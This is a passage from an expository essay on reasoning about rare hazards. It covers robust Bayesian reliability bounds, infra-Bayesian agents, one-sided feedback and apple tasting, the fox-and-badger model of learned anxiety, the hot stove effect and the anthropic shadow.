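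Before some random variation, the vehicle's settings for the rate of catastrophic damage put 88% probability on rates up to 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, 10% on rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, and 2% on higher rates. With these numbers, the upper limit is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 units of time without damage and 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ after a million. It then levels off at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, however long the vehicle survives. As with the cars, an admissible prior can put all 88% at the top of the lowest band, so the upper limit never falls below 10⁻⁸.

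The true rate can lie outside this range, although Zhao and colleagues call the estimates robust in the sense that the range contains the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁶, which the settings allow with a small probability. The vehicle then has a 37% chance of surviving a million units of time, after which the upper limit would be about 35 times too low. The range covers the estimates that different priors produce from the record, and these can all be wrong if the record was lucky.

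For recurrent events, the engineer keeps the Gamma prior but gives ranges for its mean and its strength, which is measured as a length of time. The highest posterior mean always comes from the highest prior mean. If the observed rate is below that prior mean, the engineer uses the greatest strength to give the prior more weight. If the observed rate is above it, the engineer uses the least strength to give the data more weight. The lowest posterior mean comes from the lowest prior mean, with the greatest strength if the observed rate is above it and the least if the observed rate is below it.

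Suppose experts disagree about how often a reactor loses outside power. Their estimates range from 0.02 to 0.05 losses a year, and they think these estimates deserve as much weight as 20 to 80 years of experience.

| Record | Observed rate | Range of posterior means | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.020 to 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1 loss in 40 years | 0.025 | 0.022 to 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 8 losses in 40 years | 0.200 | 0.080 to 0.150 | 0.070 |

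The range narrows when the record agrees with the experts and can widen when it contradicts them. This widening is a useful warning that an ordinary Gamma prior doesn't give. A set of priors that all have the same strength doesn't give it either, because its range narrows at the same pace whatever the data. But the observed rate of 0.200 is still outside the range in the last row. In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues found that the estimator needs many more observations to get close to the true rate if the initial range excludes that rate and the engineer trusts the range strongly.

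### The underwater mission

Zhao and colleagues tested both estimators in a simulated mission with six chains arranged in a hexagon. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle updated its ranges and passed them to a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state, such as damage, for every possible plan. An acceptable plan had to meet the 5% limit on catastrophe, and its expected energy use could not exceed what the battery had left. The vehicle chose the acceptable plan that cleaned the most chains, breaking ties at random. If no acceptable plan included the current chain, it moved on to the next.

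By the time it reached the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning. Zhao and colleagues also timed the calculations over ten runs. The model checker took nearly all of the time, with a negligible share going to the estimators. The number of plans starts at 64 and halves with each chain.

The mission therefore showed that a vehicle can recalculate its ranges and change its plans as it goes. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting caution is right. One simulated mission can't show whether an acceptable plan leads to catastrophe at most 5% of the time, and the outcome depends on band probabilities that somebody had to supply. Zhao and colleagues accept that even partial priors can be hard to establish.

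### Records that omit the type of failure

Conservative inference can also go wrong when records are incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when a plan is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss). Logs often show that it failed but not how. Finding out can take a lot of work, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

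Let p be the probability of a false alarm and q the probability of a miss. The assessor wants to limit their sum. If the log shows k failures in n decisions without their types, the probability of the record is

(p + q)ᵏ(1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If it shows j false alarms and k − j misses, the probability is

pʲqᵏ⁻ʲ(1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When there are no failures, the two expressions are the same, so the missing detail makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after a long safe record. Their assessor was 90% confident that the monitor met a goal of 1.09 failures per ten billion decisions.

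Suppose the log identifies the failure as a false alarm, and the assessor has set a floor only for the total failure rate. The sceptic can then claim that a good monitor's rare failures are all misses, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. The lowest possible confidence in the monitor drops to zero, and no amount of later success can raise it. If the log had not given the type of failure, later successes could have restored the same assessor's lost confidence.

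The zero comes from a weak constraint, which allows a good monitor to be incapable of false alarms. Few engineers believe that, and they can rule it out by setting a separate floor for each type. Salako and Muhammad use 10⁻¹⁵ for both. Recovery is then possible but slow. If the failure comes after about 900 billion safe decisions, the assessor needs about ten trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type is unknown. This is because the sceptic can still suppose that false alarms are extremely rare in a good monitor and common in a bad one, which an assessor who doesn't know the type can't do.

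Strangely, a vaguer record can justify more confidence, because the CBI guarantee covers priors only in combination with the evidence the assessor actually used. For any one prior, confidence based on the vague record is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible split into false alarms and misses. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the claim may hold on the vague record but fail under one of the splits. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to run the detailed calculation for every possible split (three of them if there were two failures) and report the lowest result.

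Their figures come from theorems and illustrative targets rather than logs of real cars. They show that the error can be enormous under a sceptical prior, but not that real assessments have been wrong by that much.

### Worst-case choices in a simple simulation

An agent can also use a set of hypotheses to choose its actions. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. It distinguishes uncertainty to which the agent can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, to which it cannot. The agent averages over the first, assumes the worst about the second, and picks the action with the highest resulting value. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent doesn't simply apply Bayes' theorem. It also keeps the value it would have had there as a constant, so that the plan it chose in advance remains the best one.

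Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their main test of learning, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying option occasionally loses the agent 1,000 units. Aryal and colleagues call this option a trap, but the agent can continue after the loss, so the loss is a recoverable failure in the sense used here. Their results are consistent with runs of 100 choices and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent takes the trapped option.

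The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to this and assumes the worst, though it has an ordinary prior over which option gives more reward. A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best, while an agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best policy for someone who knows the world.

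| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
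| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The greedy Bayesian agent does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior is right, but it meets a catastrophe in about two thirds of runs when its prior is badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this without knowing how common risky worlds are.

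The last three rows show that when nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Taking the worse option every time in a safe world would lose 40 units, and the infra-Bayesian agent loses 39.6. It almost always takes the worse option, even though it has learned which one gives more reward.

The comparison also makes the infra-Bayesian agent look a little better than it should, because the wrong prior is so extreme. In a risky world, each use of the trapped option loses 10 units on average through catastrophes, and the option otherwise pays 0.4 more than its rival. An agent that knows which option pays better should therefore avoid the trapped one if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a 10% prior on a risky world would probably have avoided it too. Where fewer than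 4% of worlds are risky, avoiding the option entirely is too cautious.

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues involves no learning. One option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step, and perhaps an opponent chooses them. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second option because it guarantees at least a 0.4 probability of reward. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, although Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior leads to the same choice. They present the work as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and problems without changing states.

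### Whether the constraints are any less arbitrary

A critic can object that these methods only move the arbitrary choice. The engineer no longer has to invent a curve, but must still choose a goal, a confidence and a floor, or decide which hypotheses belong in the set. Changing the confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the required mileage from 476 million to 69 million miles, and a company that wants its car on the road has an incentive to report 90%. Likewise, the infra-Bayesian agent is cautious because its designers chose to include risky worlds in the set.

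Defenders of the method reply that the engineer assumes less. A Beta prior also implies a confidence in the goal, along with a probability for every other range of rates, so replacing it with a constraint only removes assumptions. The remaining assumptions are also easier to check. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on how many similar, similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods for questioning experts, which American risk assessors used for nuclear plants when they lacked data. These methods let others inspect a judgement, but they don't uncover an existing true prior.

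Engineers can also vary each constraint and see what changes. For the cars, making the goal ten times less strict raises the 69 million miles only to 76 million. The floor hardly matters until there is a death, so before then nearly all the disagreement is about the confidence. A critic can therefore see which number to dispute, which is much harder with the tail of a Beta distribution. If new evidence supports another constraint, the set of priors shrinks and the conclusions become less pessimistic.

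This reply answers the charge that nothing has been gained, but a judgement is still needed. If an assessor refuses to state any confidence in the goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however long the car is tested, because the set then includes priors that give probability 1 to the car being bad. Someone also has to justify being 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini's difficulty with very reliable systems also applies here, since most of the final confidence was there before the test began.

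For the tracker, a set of priors makes the first premise easier to meet. The engineer only needs a set that contains the prior that fits the world, although the model of how failures occur still has to be right. But the agent deliberately gives up calibration. It acts on the highest risk given by any prior in the set, so its stated risks will usually be too high. The wider the engineer makes the set to be sure of including the right prior, the more often the agent will refuse risks worth taking.

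## Avoidance stops the agent from learning

An agent that refuses a risk also loses the evidence it would have gained by taking it. The third premise of the argument for the tracker, that the agent keeps observing the hazard, may therefore fail. An agent that is too bold keeps taking the risk and eventually experiences the failures that correct it, but one that is too cautious may never learn that it is.

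### One-sided feedback

An agent gets one-sided feedback when it can learn about a hazard only by exposing itself to it. Computer scientists study a simple version called apple tasting, in which a learner looks at one apple after another and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only if it tastes it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a court that keeps people in prison because it predicts that they will reoffend, and so never learns which of them would not have. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's history shows a star in place of the answer for every item it declined, so a robot that always avoids the short route would have only stars in its history.

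A robot can make more mistakes when it doesn't see the outcomes of the routes it declines. Suppose every route is either always safe or always fatal to the cargo, and the robot meets a long series of them. If all routes but one are safe, the robot can cross everywhere until its first failure, which identifies the bad route, so it makes at most one mistake. If all routes but one are dangerous, a robot that saw every outcome could decline everything until it spotted the safe route, again making at most one mistake. Under one-sided feedback this plan fails, because the robot learns nothing when it declines. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes over T rounds then grows in proportion to √T in the worst case.

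One-sided feedback can also favour too much trust. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a credit card company that must investigate a transaction to learn immediately whether it is fraudulent. Investigating is the cautious action, and it is also the one that provides information, so a company that wrongly trusts some kind of transaction may go on trusting it. For the robot and most animals, the risky action provides the information instead.

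### Foxes, rabbits and badgers

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, model the problem as a fable. A fox decides whether to dig up each burrow it comes across. It gains 1 unit if it finds a rabbit, loses 1 unit if it finds a badger, and gains nothing if it walks away. In a good environment, a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, so digging gains the fox 0.5 units on average. In a bad environment, three quarters do, so digging loses it 0.5 units on average. The fox knows these figures and that the two environments are equally common, but it doesn't know which one it lives in.

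Badgers hurt the fox but never kill it. It has a 5% chance per burrow of dying from other causes, so it values each later burrow at 95% of the one before. Meacham and Bergstrom find the best policy by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each choice from the values of the situations it can lead to. The fox should dig as long as its estimated probability that the environment is bad stays below a fixed threshold. Once it stops digging, it gets no more evidence, so it never starts again.

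After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the surviving foxes in good environments believe theirs is probably bad. Only 0.2% of the foxes in bad environments make the opposite mistake.

### Why one fox in nine gives up

Both figures follow from a short calculation. A badger is three times as likely in a bad environment as in a good one, so each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. The odds start at 1 to 1, and after any record they are

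3^(badgers − rabbits)

When badgers lead by one, the fox puts the probability of a bad environment at 75%. The next dig loses 0.25 units on average, but digging is still worthwhile because finding a rabbit might lead to a long series of profitable burrows. When badgers lead by two, the probability is 90%. The next dig loses 0.4 units on average, and what the fox might learn no longer makes up for the loss, so it quits.

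Let h be the probability that, in a good environment, the badgers' lead ever rises by one from where it is now. The next burrow may contain a badger, which raises the lead at once. Otherwise it contains a rabbit, and the lead has to rise by two:

h = 1/4 + (3/4)h²

The solutions are 1 and 1/3, and the right one is 1/3 because rabbits pull ahead in the long run, so the lead may never rise. A fox quits only if the lead rises by one twice, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1%. Nearly all the foxes that ever quit do so within 20 burrows.

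In a bad environment, badgers pull ahead in the long run, so every fox that lives long enough quits. The 0.2% have been lucky so far and have not yet learned that the environment is bad. Mistaken fear is permanent in this model because a fox that quits stops learning and can't discover its mistake.

Meacham and Bergstrom argue that any rule that made the foxes even slightly more optimistic would earn them less on average. One can check this with the formulas for this kind of random walk.

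| The fox quits when badgers lead by | Foxes in good environments that ever quit | Lifetime payoff in a good environment | Lifetime payoff in a bad environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 9.92 | −3.19 | 3.36 |

Waiting for a lead of three would rescue two thirds of the trapped foxes, but the foxes in bad environments would lose more than the others gained. The balance depends on how long a fox can expect to live. If the death rate were 1% per burrow instead of 5%, the best policy would be to quit at a lead of four, and fewer foxes in good environments would be trapped, though still about 1.2%.

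### Calibrated and still too cautious

The trapped foxes are wrong about their environment, but their beliefs are calibrated. If 1,000 foxes live in good environments and 1,000 in bad ones, and all of them live long enough, about 111 of the first group and all 1,000 of the second will quit. Each of these 1,111 foxes assigns a 90% probability to being in a bad environment, and 1,000 of them, or 90%, are right. The other 10% are in good environments and miss out on 0.5 units at every burrow they pass.

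The fox can therefore be far too cautious for the place where it lives, even with a correct prior, calibrated beliefs and the best available policy. Unlike the mice in Shen and Dayan's model, whose fearful priors made them timid from the start, the foxes all start out alike and differ only in their luck.

In good environments, one fox in nine never comes to take the risks worth taking, contrary to the argument's conclusion, even though nobody could have advised it better than the tracker did on the same evidence. The third premise fails because these foxes stop observing when they follow the best policy. Requiring every fox to keep digging would satisfy the premise but lower the average payoff.

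The robot at the short route can get stuck in the same way. It starts from Beta(1, 99), and with k failures in n crossings its estimate reaches the threshold of 0.02 when k is at least 1 + n/50. If the true hazard rate is 0.01, the route is worth 0.5 units a trip, but the robot has about a 17% chance of eventually abandoning it for good after an unlucky run of failures. If the true rate is 0.03, the robot is certain to abandon the route eventually.

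### Foxes that can listen first

Warning signs weaken the trap, because they provide some evidence even when the agent stays away. In Meacham and Bergstrom's second model, both good and bad environments have badgers in a fifth of their burrows, and the fox can listen before it digs. The average loudness is 0 for rabbits and 2 for badgers in good environments, but badgers in bad environments average 1, which makes them harder to tell from rabbits. Loudness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. The fox now loses 19 units if it digs up a badger and still gains 1 if it digs up a rabbit, so it should dig only if the probability of a badger is below 1 in 20.

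A fox that is sure of a good environment digs at any burrow quieter than 0.81. A fox that is sure of a bad one digs only at burrows quieter than 0.11, so it passes up about 41% of the rabbits, compared with 5% for the first fox. Between these values, the decision depends on the fox's beliefs about the environment.

After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments wrongly believe that theirs is bad, compared with 4.5% for the opposite error. That ratio is about two to one, down from more than fifty to one in the first model. The two models differ in other ways too, so listening may not explain the whole change, but it does mean that no fox is stuck forever, because a fox still hears something at the burrows it walks away from. Correction is slow, though, because a fox that wrongly thinks its environment is bad no longer digs at the moderately noisy burrows that would reveal the mistake.

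Listening also gives a fox a second way to become overcautious. Without ever having met a badger, it may hear a run of sounds more typical of a bad environment. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate that the two routes may correspond to different anxiety disorders, one that follows a trauma and another that follows a general belief that danger is hard to detect. Their model is too simple to establish this, and it leaves out how anxiety can cause the failures a person fears, as when a nervous student does badly in a test.

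### The hot stove effect

The fable illustrates a more general pattern, which the organisation theorists Denrell and March had already named the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they correct their overestimates of an option but not their underestimates. Denrell and March offered this as an explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty.

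Even partial avoidance can bias a learner's estimate of an option. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from an option with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. The learner then averages all the payoffs. A first average of 1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, because ten new payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. Positive and negative first averages are equally likely, but the negative ones are diluted less, so the final average has an expected value of −0.141 and falls below zero 58.7% of the time. Denrell proves that the expected final average is too low whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample.

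The bias in the average belief depends on a poor learning rule, though other parts of the effect don't. It arises when learners ignore how little evidence is behind an estimate, either by taking plain averages or by giving a fixed weight to the latest payoff. Bayesian learners with a correct prior allow for sample size, and Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average however they choose their samples. The foxes are calibrated for the same reason.

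A majority of Bayesian learners can still be too pessimistic. If payoffs and the prior are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner samples as before, 53.4% of final beliefs are negative, although only half of the options are bad. If the payoff variance is five times as large, 57.7% are negative. The average belief stays at zero because the pessimists have less evidence and hold milder beliefs than the optimists.

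Optimal learning doesn't remove the aversion to risk either. Denrell's earlier article, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), shows that a decision maker who is neutral towards risk may learn to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even with the best learning policy. But a strong preference for a clearly worse option is usually a sign of a bad rule. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, apply a condition from the 2007 theory to a task in which the safe option always pays 1 and the risky one averages 1.5. Their learners have a learning rate α and a number β that measures how strictly they choose whichever option looks better. In the long run, they choose the safe option more often than the better, risky one if

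α(β + 1) > 2

With β = 7, a learner with α = 0.5 is well over the limit, and one with α = 0.1 is well under it. A learner can escape just by reacting less to each payoff, if it has time to learn slowly.

When a hazard is rare, learners may come to seek risk instead of avoiding it. According to the 2007 article, this can happen if the uncertain option usually yields a small gain and occasionally a large loss, as the short route does. If its hazard rate were exactly 0.02, both routes would have the same expected payoff, but 82% of robots would complete their first ten crossings safely. A robot that judged the short route by its average payoff so far would prefer it until the first failure. The hot stove effect is therefore a problem for a hazard tracker mainly after a failure, or when failures are common enough to happen early.

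### Animals that learn too fast

In *Predator or provider?*, Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 animals that repeatedly meet people, some dangerous, some neutral and some who bring food. At each encounter an animal either stays or flees. If it stays, it loses 1 unit of energy with a dangerous person and gains 1 with a person who brings food. If it flees, it always loses 0.25 units in the main simulations and learns nothing from the encounter. No animal dies in the model.

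These animals are not Bayesian. Each has only a probability of fleeing, which starts at one half and changes after every encounter for which the animal stays:

new probability = (1 − W) × old probability + W × L

L is 1 after a dangerous encounter and 0 after any other, and W is the weight of the latest experience. A dangerous encounter multiplies the animal's probability of staying by 1 − W. If W is 0.1, one dangerous encounter reduces the probability from 0.50 to 0.45. If W is 0.9, the probability falls to 0.05, so the animal waits 20 encounters on average before it stays again. A second dangerous encounter raises the average wait to 200 encounters.

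The fast learners did well where most people were dangerous, because fleeing was the right choice there. Where people who brought food outnumbered dangerous ones, many of the animals still fled and missed energy they could have gained. If everyone is either dangerous or brings food, staying is the better policy as long as fewer than 62.5% of people are dangerous. But at a weight of 0.9, the equation implies that waits lengthen without limit once more than about 10% are dangerous, because longer runs of bad encounters multiply the wait faster than they become rare.

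Slow learners avoid this trap but make a different mistake. They flee about as often as they meet dangerous people, so when 40% of people are dangerous, they flee from about 40% of encounters, even though the best choice at that level is never to flee. Animals that could recognise individual people did better in mixed populations after enough encounters. Fast learning was always an advantage for them, because one dangerous person no longer affected how they judged the rest. But an animal that recognises everyone has to learn about each new person separately, so it does worse than one that generalises when people are nearly all alike.

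### Counting the value of information

An agent can avoid some of this by looking more than one step ahead. The fearful robot with the prior Beta(1, 19) never used a fairly safe route because it considered only the next crossing. Suppose it considers a trial instead, in which it crosses until its first failure and then goes round for good. By its own beliefs, it will reach the next crossing after n safe ones with probability 19/(19 + n), and that crossing has an expected gain of 1 − 50/(20 + n). The crossing therefore contributes

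[19/(19 + n)] × [1 − 50/(20 + n)]

to the expected result. These amounts are negative for the first 30 crossings and add up to a loss of about 12 units, after which they turn positive. The trial breaks even if the robot expects about 182 trips at this site, and over 1,000 trips its expected gain is 27 units. A better plan would forgive a late failure and break even sooner.

This remedy takes computing time and causes some early losses. It works when the agent will face the same hazard for a long time and exploration can't kill it. It doesn't help the unlucky foxes, because their policy already includes the value of information. It can also make behaviour harder to interpret. *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* shows that a more risk-averse decision maker may be more willing to take a risky action, because the information reduces the risks it will face later.

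Thompson sampling approximates this foresight by acting on a random draw from the posterior. The fearful robot gives the short route a 32% chance of being worth taking, so it would take that route on its first trip with a probability of 32%. A fox that is 90% sure its environment is bad would still dig at one burrow in ten. Grant and Leslie prove that, for apple tasting with d measured features per item, the method's total loss over T rounds grows no faster than √(dT log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Their guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it depends on the first premise. Thompson sampling also explores more than the fox's short life justifies.

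### Cheap probes

An agent may be able to get the information without taking the full risk. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a formal version called the revealing action, which always incurs a loss of one unit and is the only action that gives any feedback. Unlike an ordinary crossing, such a probe never brings a reward, so the agent should use it only while the result could still change its decision.

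Suppose the robot loses 0.2 units each time it sends a cart over the short route, and another 5 units if the cart fails. If the hazard rate is 0.10, the first failure takes ten attempts on average. Over those attempts, the robot would lose about 7 units by sending the cart and 40 by crossing itself. If the rate is 0.005, the robot would also lose about 7 units by sending the cart for the 31 safe crossings that the fearful robot needs, but it would gain about 23 by making them itself. Sending the cart therefore helps the robot if the route is dangerous, but is unnecessary if it is safe.

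The probe must also face the same hazard as the robot. If the bridge fails under heavy loads and the cart is light, 31 safe probes are weak evidence about the robot's risk. A tracker that counts them as full exposures would become more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Watching others

An agent can learn from other agents' experience with almost no risk or effort. If a fox that has quit digging can see what other foxes find in their burrows, it keeps updating its odds, and in a good environment it will eventually dig again. This works as long as at least one fox is still digging. The chance that three independent foxes in a good environment all quit is 1 in 729.

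Goumas and colleagues tested the idea by reducing the share of dangerous people from 80% to 20% halfway through a simulation. Fast learners on their own kept fleeing almost every time. Those that could also watch one other animal's encounter at each step soon fled no more often than slow learners. The simulation assumed that observers learned as much from a watched encounter as from their own, which probably overstates how much animals learn by watching.

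Seeing what others choose can also help, even without seeing their outcomes. Toyokawa and colleagues ran online experiments with 585 people, of whom 185 chose alone and 400 chose in groups of two to eight. Group members saw how many others had chosen each option but not what they had earned. In simulations with learning parameters fitted to these people, moderate copying led to more risk-taking where the risky option was better. The few who still choose that option draw others back to it, and those who return gather new evidence of their own. Where the risky option was worse, copying sometimes increased risk-taking too, but by less. Very strong copying is dangerous in their model because a group can get stuck on whichever option happened to be popular at the start.

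The observer also has to consider why the others behave as they do. Fleeing spreads fear whether or not there was a reason to flee. When Goumas and colleagues let animals learn from alarm calls, they started every animal with no tendency to flee, because alarms about unknown people would have spread misinformation. The hot stove effect can also bias shared records. Denrell notes that customers avoid products with bad reviews, so fewer people correct bad reviews than good ones.

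### Scheduled retesting

An agent can also retest an avoided hazard at fixed intervals, whatever it believes. Suppose the short route has a true hazard rate of 0.01, but the robot failed on its first two crossings, leaving it with Beta(3, 99). It needs 49 safe crossings to bring its estimate back below 0.02, and it has a 61% chance of making them without another failure. If it does so by retesting on every tenth trip, this takes 490 trips, and it forgoes about 220 units by going round on the others. If it retests on every hundredth trip, this takes 4,900 trips, and it forgoes about 2,400 units. But if the true rate is 0.10, the robot is right to avoid the route, and each retest loses 4 units on average. Over the same number of trips, retesting on every tenth trip then loses ten times as much as retesting on every hundredth.

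Retesting works quickly when failures are common, since a fox that has just quit digging will start again after finding one rabbit. When hazards are rare, it takes many tests. A compromise is to retest at growing intervals, for example on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The robot then makes 49 tests by trip 2,401 and 100 by trip 10,000. The number of tests grows as the square root of the number of trips, like the unavoidable mistakes in apple tasting, so the average loss per trip from testing falls towards zero while the robot keeps gathering evidence.

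An agent that already plans well does worse on average by retrying on a fixed schedule, unless the hazard may have fallen since it quit. A fox that digs once more after quitting, and continues only if it finds a rabbit, has an expected loss of about 0.10 units, even counting the value of the information.

An outsider who knows more than the agent can improve on this. Meacham and Bergstrom connect their model with exposure therapy, in which a patient deliberately faces a feared situation. Given only its own evidence, the fox would be foolish to dig again, but a therapist usually has good independent reasons to think the situation is safe. The therapist can also choose the exposures that the patient would learn most from and would never choose alone.

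## Traps that end the agent's learning

Retesting a hazard and looking further ahead both send the agent back to the thing it avoids. Both methods depend on the agent surviving what it finds there, which is the fourth premise of the argument for the tracker.

A failure that destroys a robot never enters that robot's record. If every failure on the short route were fatal, every surviving robot would have a perfect record, even at the dangerous sites.

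### What survival tells the survivors

In a simple example, 1,000 agents are each in their own world. Half of the worlds are safe, and in the other half each step carries a 5% risk of death. The agents know these figures but not which kind of world they are in. The chance of surviving 50 steps in a dangerous world is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so about 38 of the 500 agents there are still alive. All 500 agents in the safe worlds are alive too, so about 7% of the survivors are in dangerous worlds.

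Each survivor can work this out alone:

P(dangerous | alive after 50 steps) = (0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰)/(0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 7.1%

The survivors are calibrated even though none of them has seen a failure. Bayes' theorem allows for the dead through the factor 0.95⁵⁰.

This doesn't help the 462 agents that died. If failures were recoverable, an agent in a dangerous world would have its first failure after 20 steps on average, know at once that the world was dangerous, and stop. A fatal failure is equally good proof of danger, but the agent can't act on it.

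A wrong prior is also harder to correct. Suppose the agents had assumed that only 1% of worlds were dangerous. After 50 steps, each survivor would estimate a 0.08% chance that its own world was dangerous, about ninety times too low, and its record would contain no evidence of the mistake. The bold robot with the prior Beta(1, 999), by contrast, had about 24 failures to learn from.

### Asking only the survivors

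Survivors' records mislead an agent that pools them without counting the dead. Suppose 100 agents start work at a site where each step carries a 5% risk of death, and a newcomer arrives 50 steps later. About eight agents are still alive, and together they report 400 steps without a failure. The newcomer starts with even odds between the site being safe and it having a 5% risk per step. If it treats those 400 steps as if it had taken them itself, its odds that the site is safe become 1/0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about 800 million to one.

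But the newcomer would have heard only perfect records at either kind of site, because any agent alive to answer has one. The records therefore don't favour either possibility. The useful evidence is the number of survivors. A newcomer who learns that 92 of the 100 agents are missing knows that the site is dangerous.

A survivor's own record is different because nobody selected it for being perfect. The survivor began counting before it knew whether it would survive, and in a dangerous world it would probably not have reached step 50.

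### The anthropic shadow

Humanity has also survived every catastrophe so far. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

1. A large enough catastrophe in the past would have prevented anyone from being here today.
2. Observers therefore always find a past without such a catastrophe, however often catastrophes of that kind strike.
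3. Catastrophes that might have been fatal, but were not, are also rarer in the pasts of observers than in the pasts of planets in general.
4. Scientists estimate these risks from the frequency of catastrophes in Earth's past.
5. So their estimates are systematically too low, and the error is largest for the deadliest catastrophes.

The simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens with probability P, and if it does, there are still observers later with probability Q. Among histories with observers, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

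PQ/(PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, observers from many such planets who pooled their records would estimate the probability at 9% instead of 50%. The factor by which they underestimate it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), and denies that the historical record suffers from a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. The tracker's own update shows why the last step is doubtful. Suppose a catastrophe strikes in each period with probability p, and observers survive each one with a known probability Q. The probability of a particular history with k catastrophes in n periods, all of them survived, is

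pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ

The factor Qᵏ does not involve p, so it drops out in the rescaling and leaves the usual posterior, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). An observer who ignores the selection effect and just counts catastrophes still gets the right posterior, because lucky histories are over-represented among observers, but so are planets with low rates, and the two effects cancel.

A defender of the shadow can reply that this calculation treats humanity's existence as evidence, as it would be for an observer who didn't know in advance whether humanity would survive. Anyone who takes existence as given has to divide the probability of an empty record by the probability of surviving, which is (1 − p + pQ)ⁿ. If Q is zero, the result is 1 for every p, so an empty record is no evidence about the rate.

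The dispute is hardest to settle when one rate applies everywhere. Suppose the 1,000 worlds are either all safe or all dangerous, with equal probability. An agent present from the start that has survived 50 steps should still put the probability of danger at 7%. Someone who knows only that they are one of the survivors might say 50%, because there would be survivors in either case. Which answer fits humanity depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. A hazard tracker avoids the problem because it has a prior before its first exposure. The shadow can still affect it if its designers based that prior on records of surviving machines.

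### Agents that try everything

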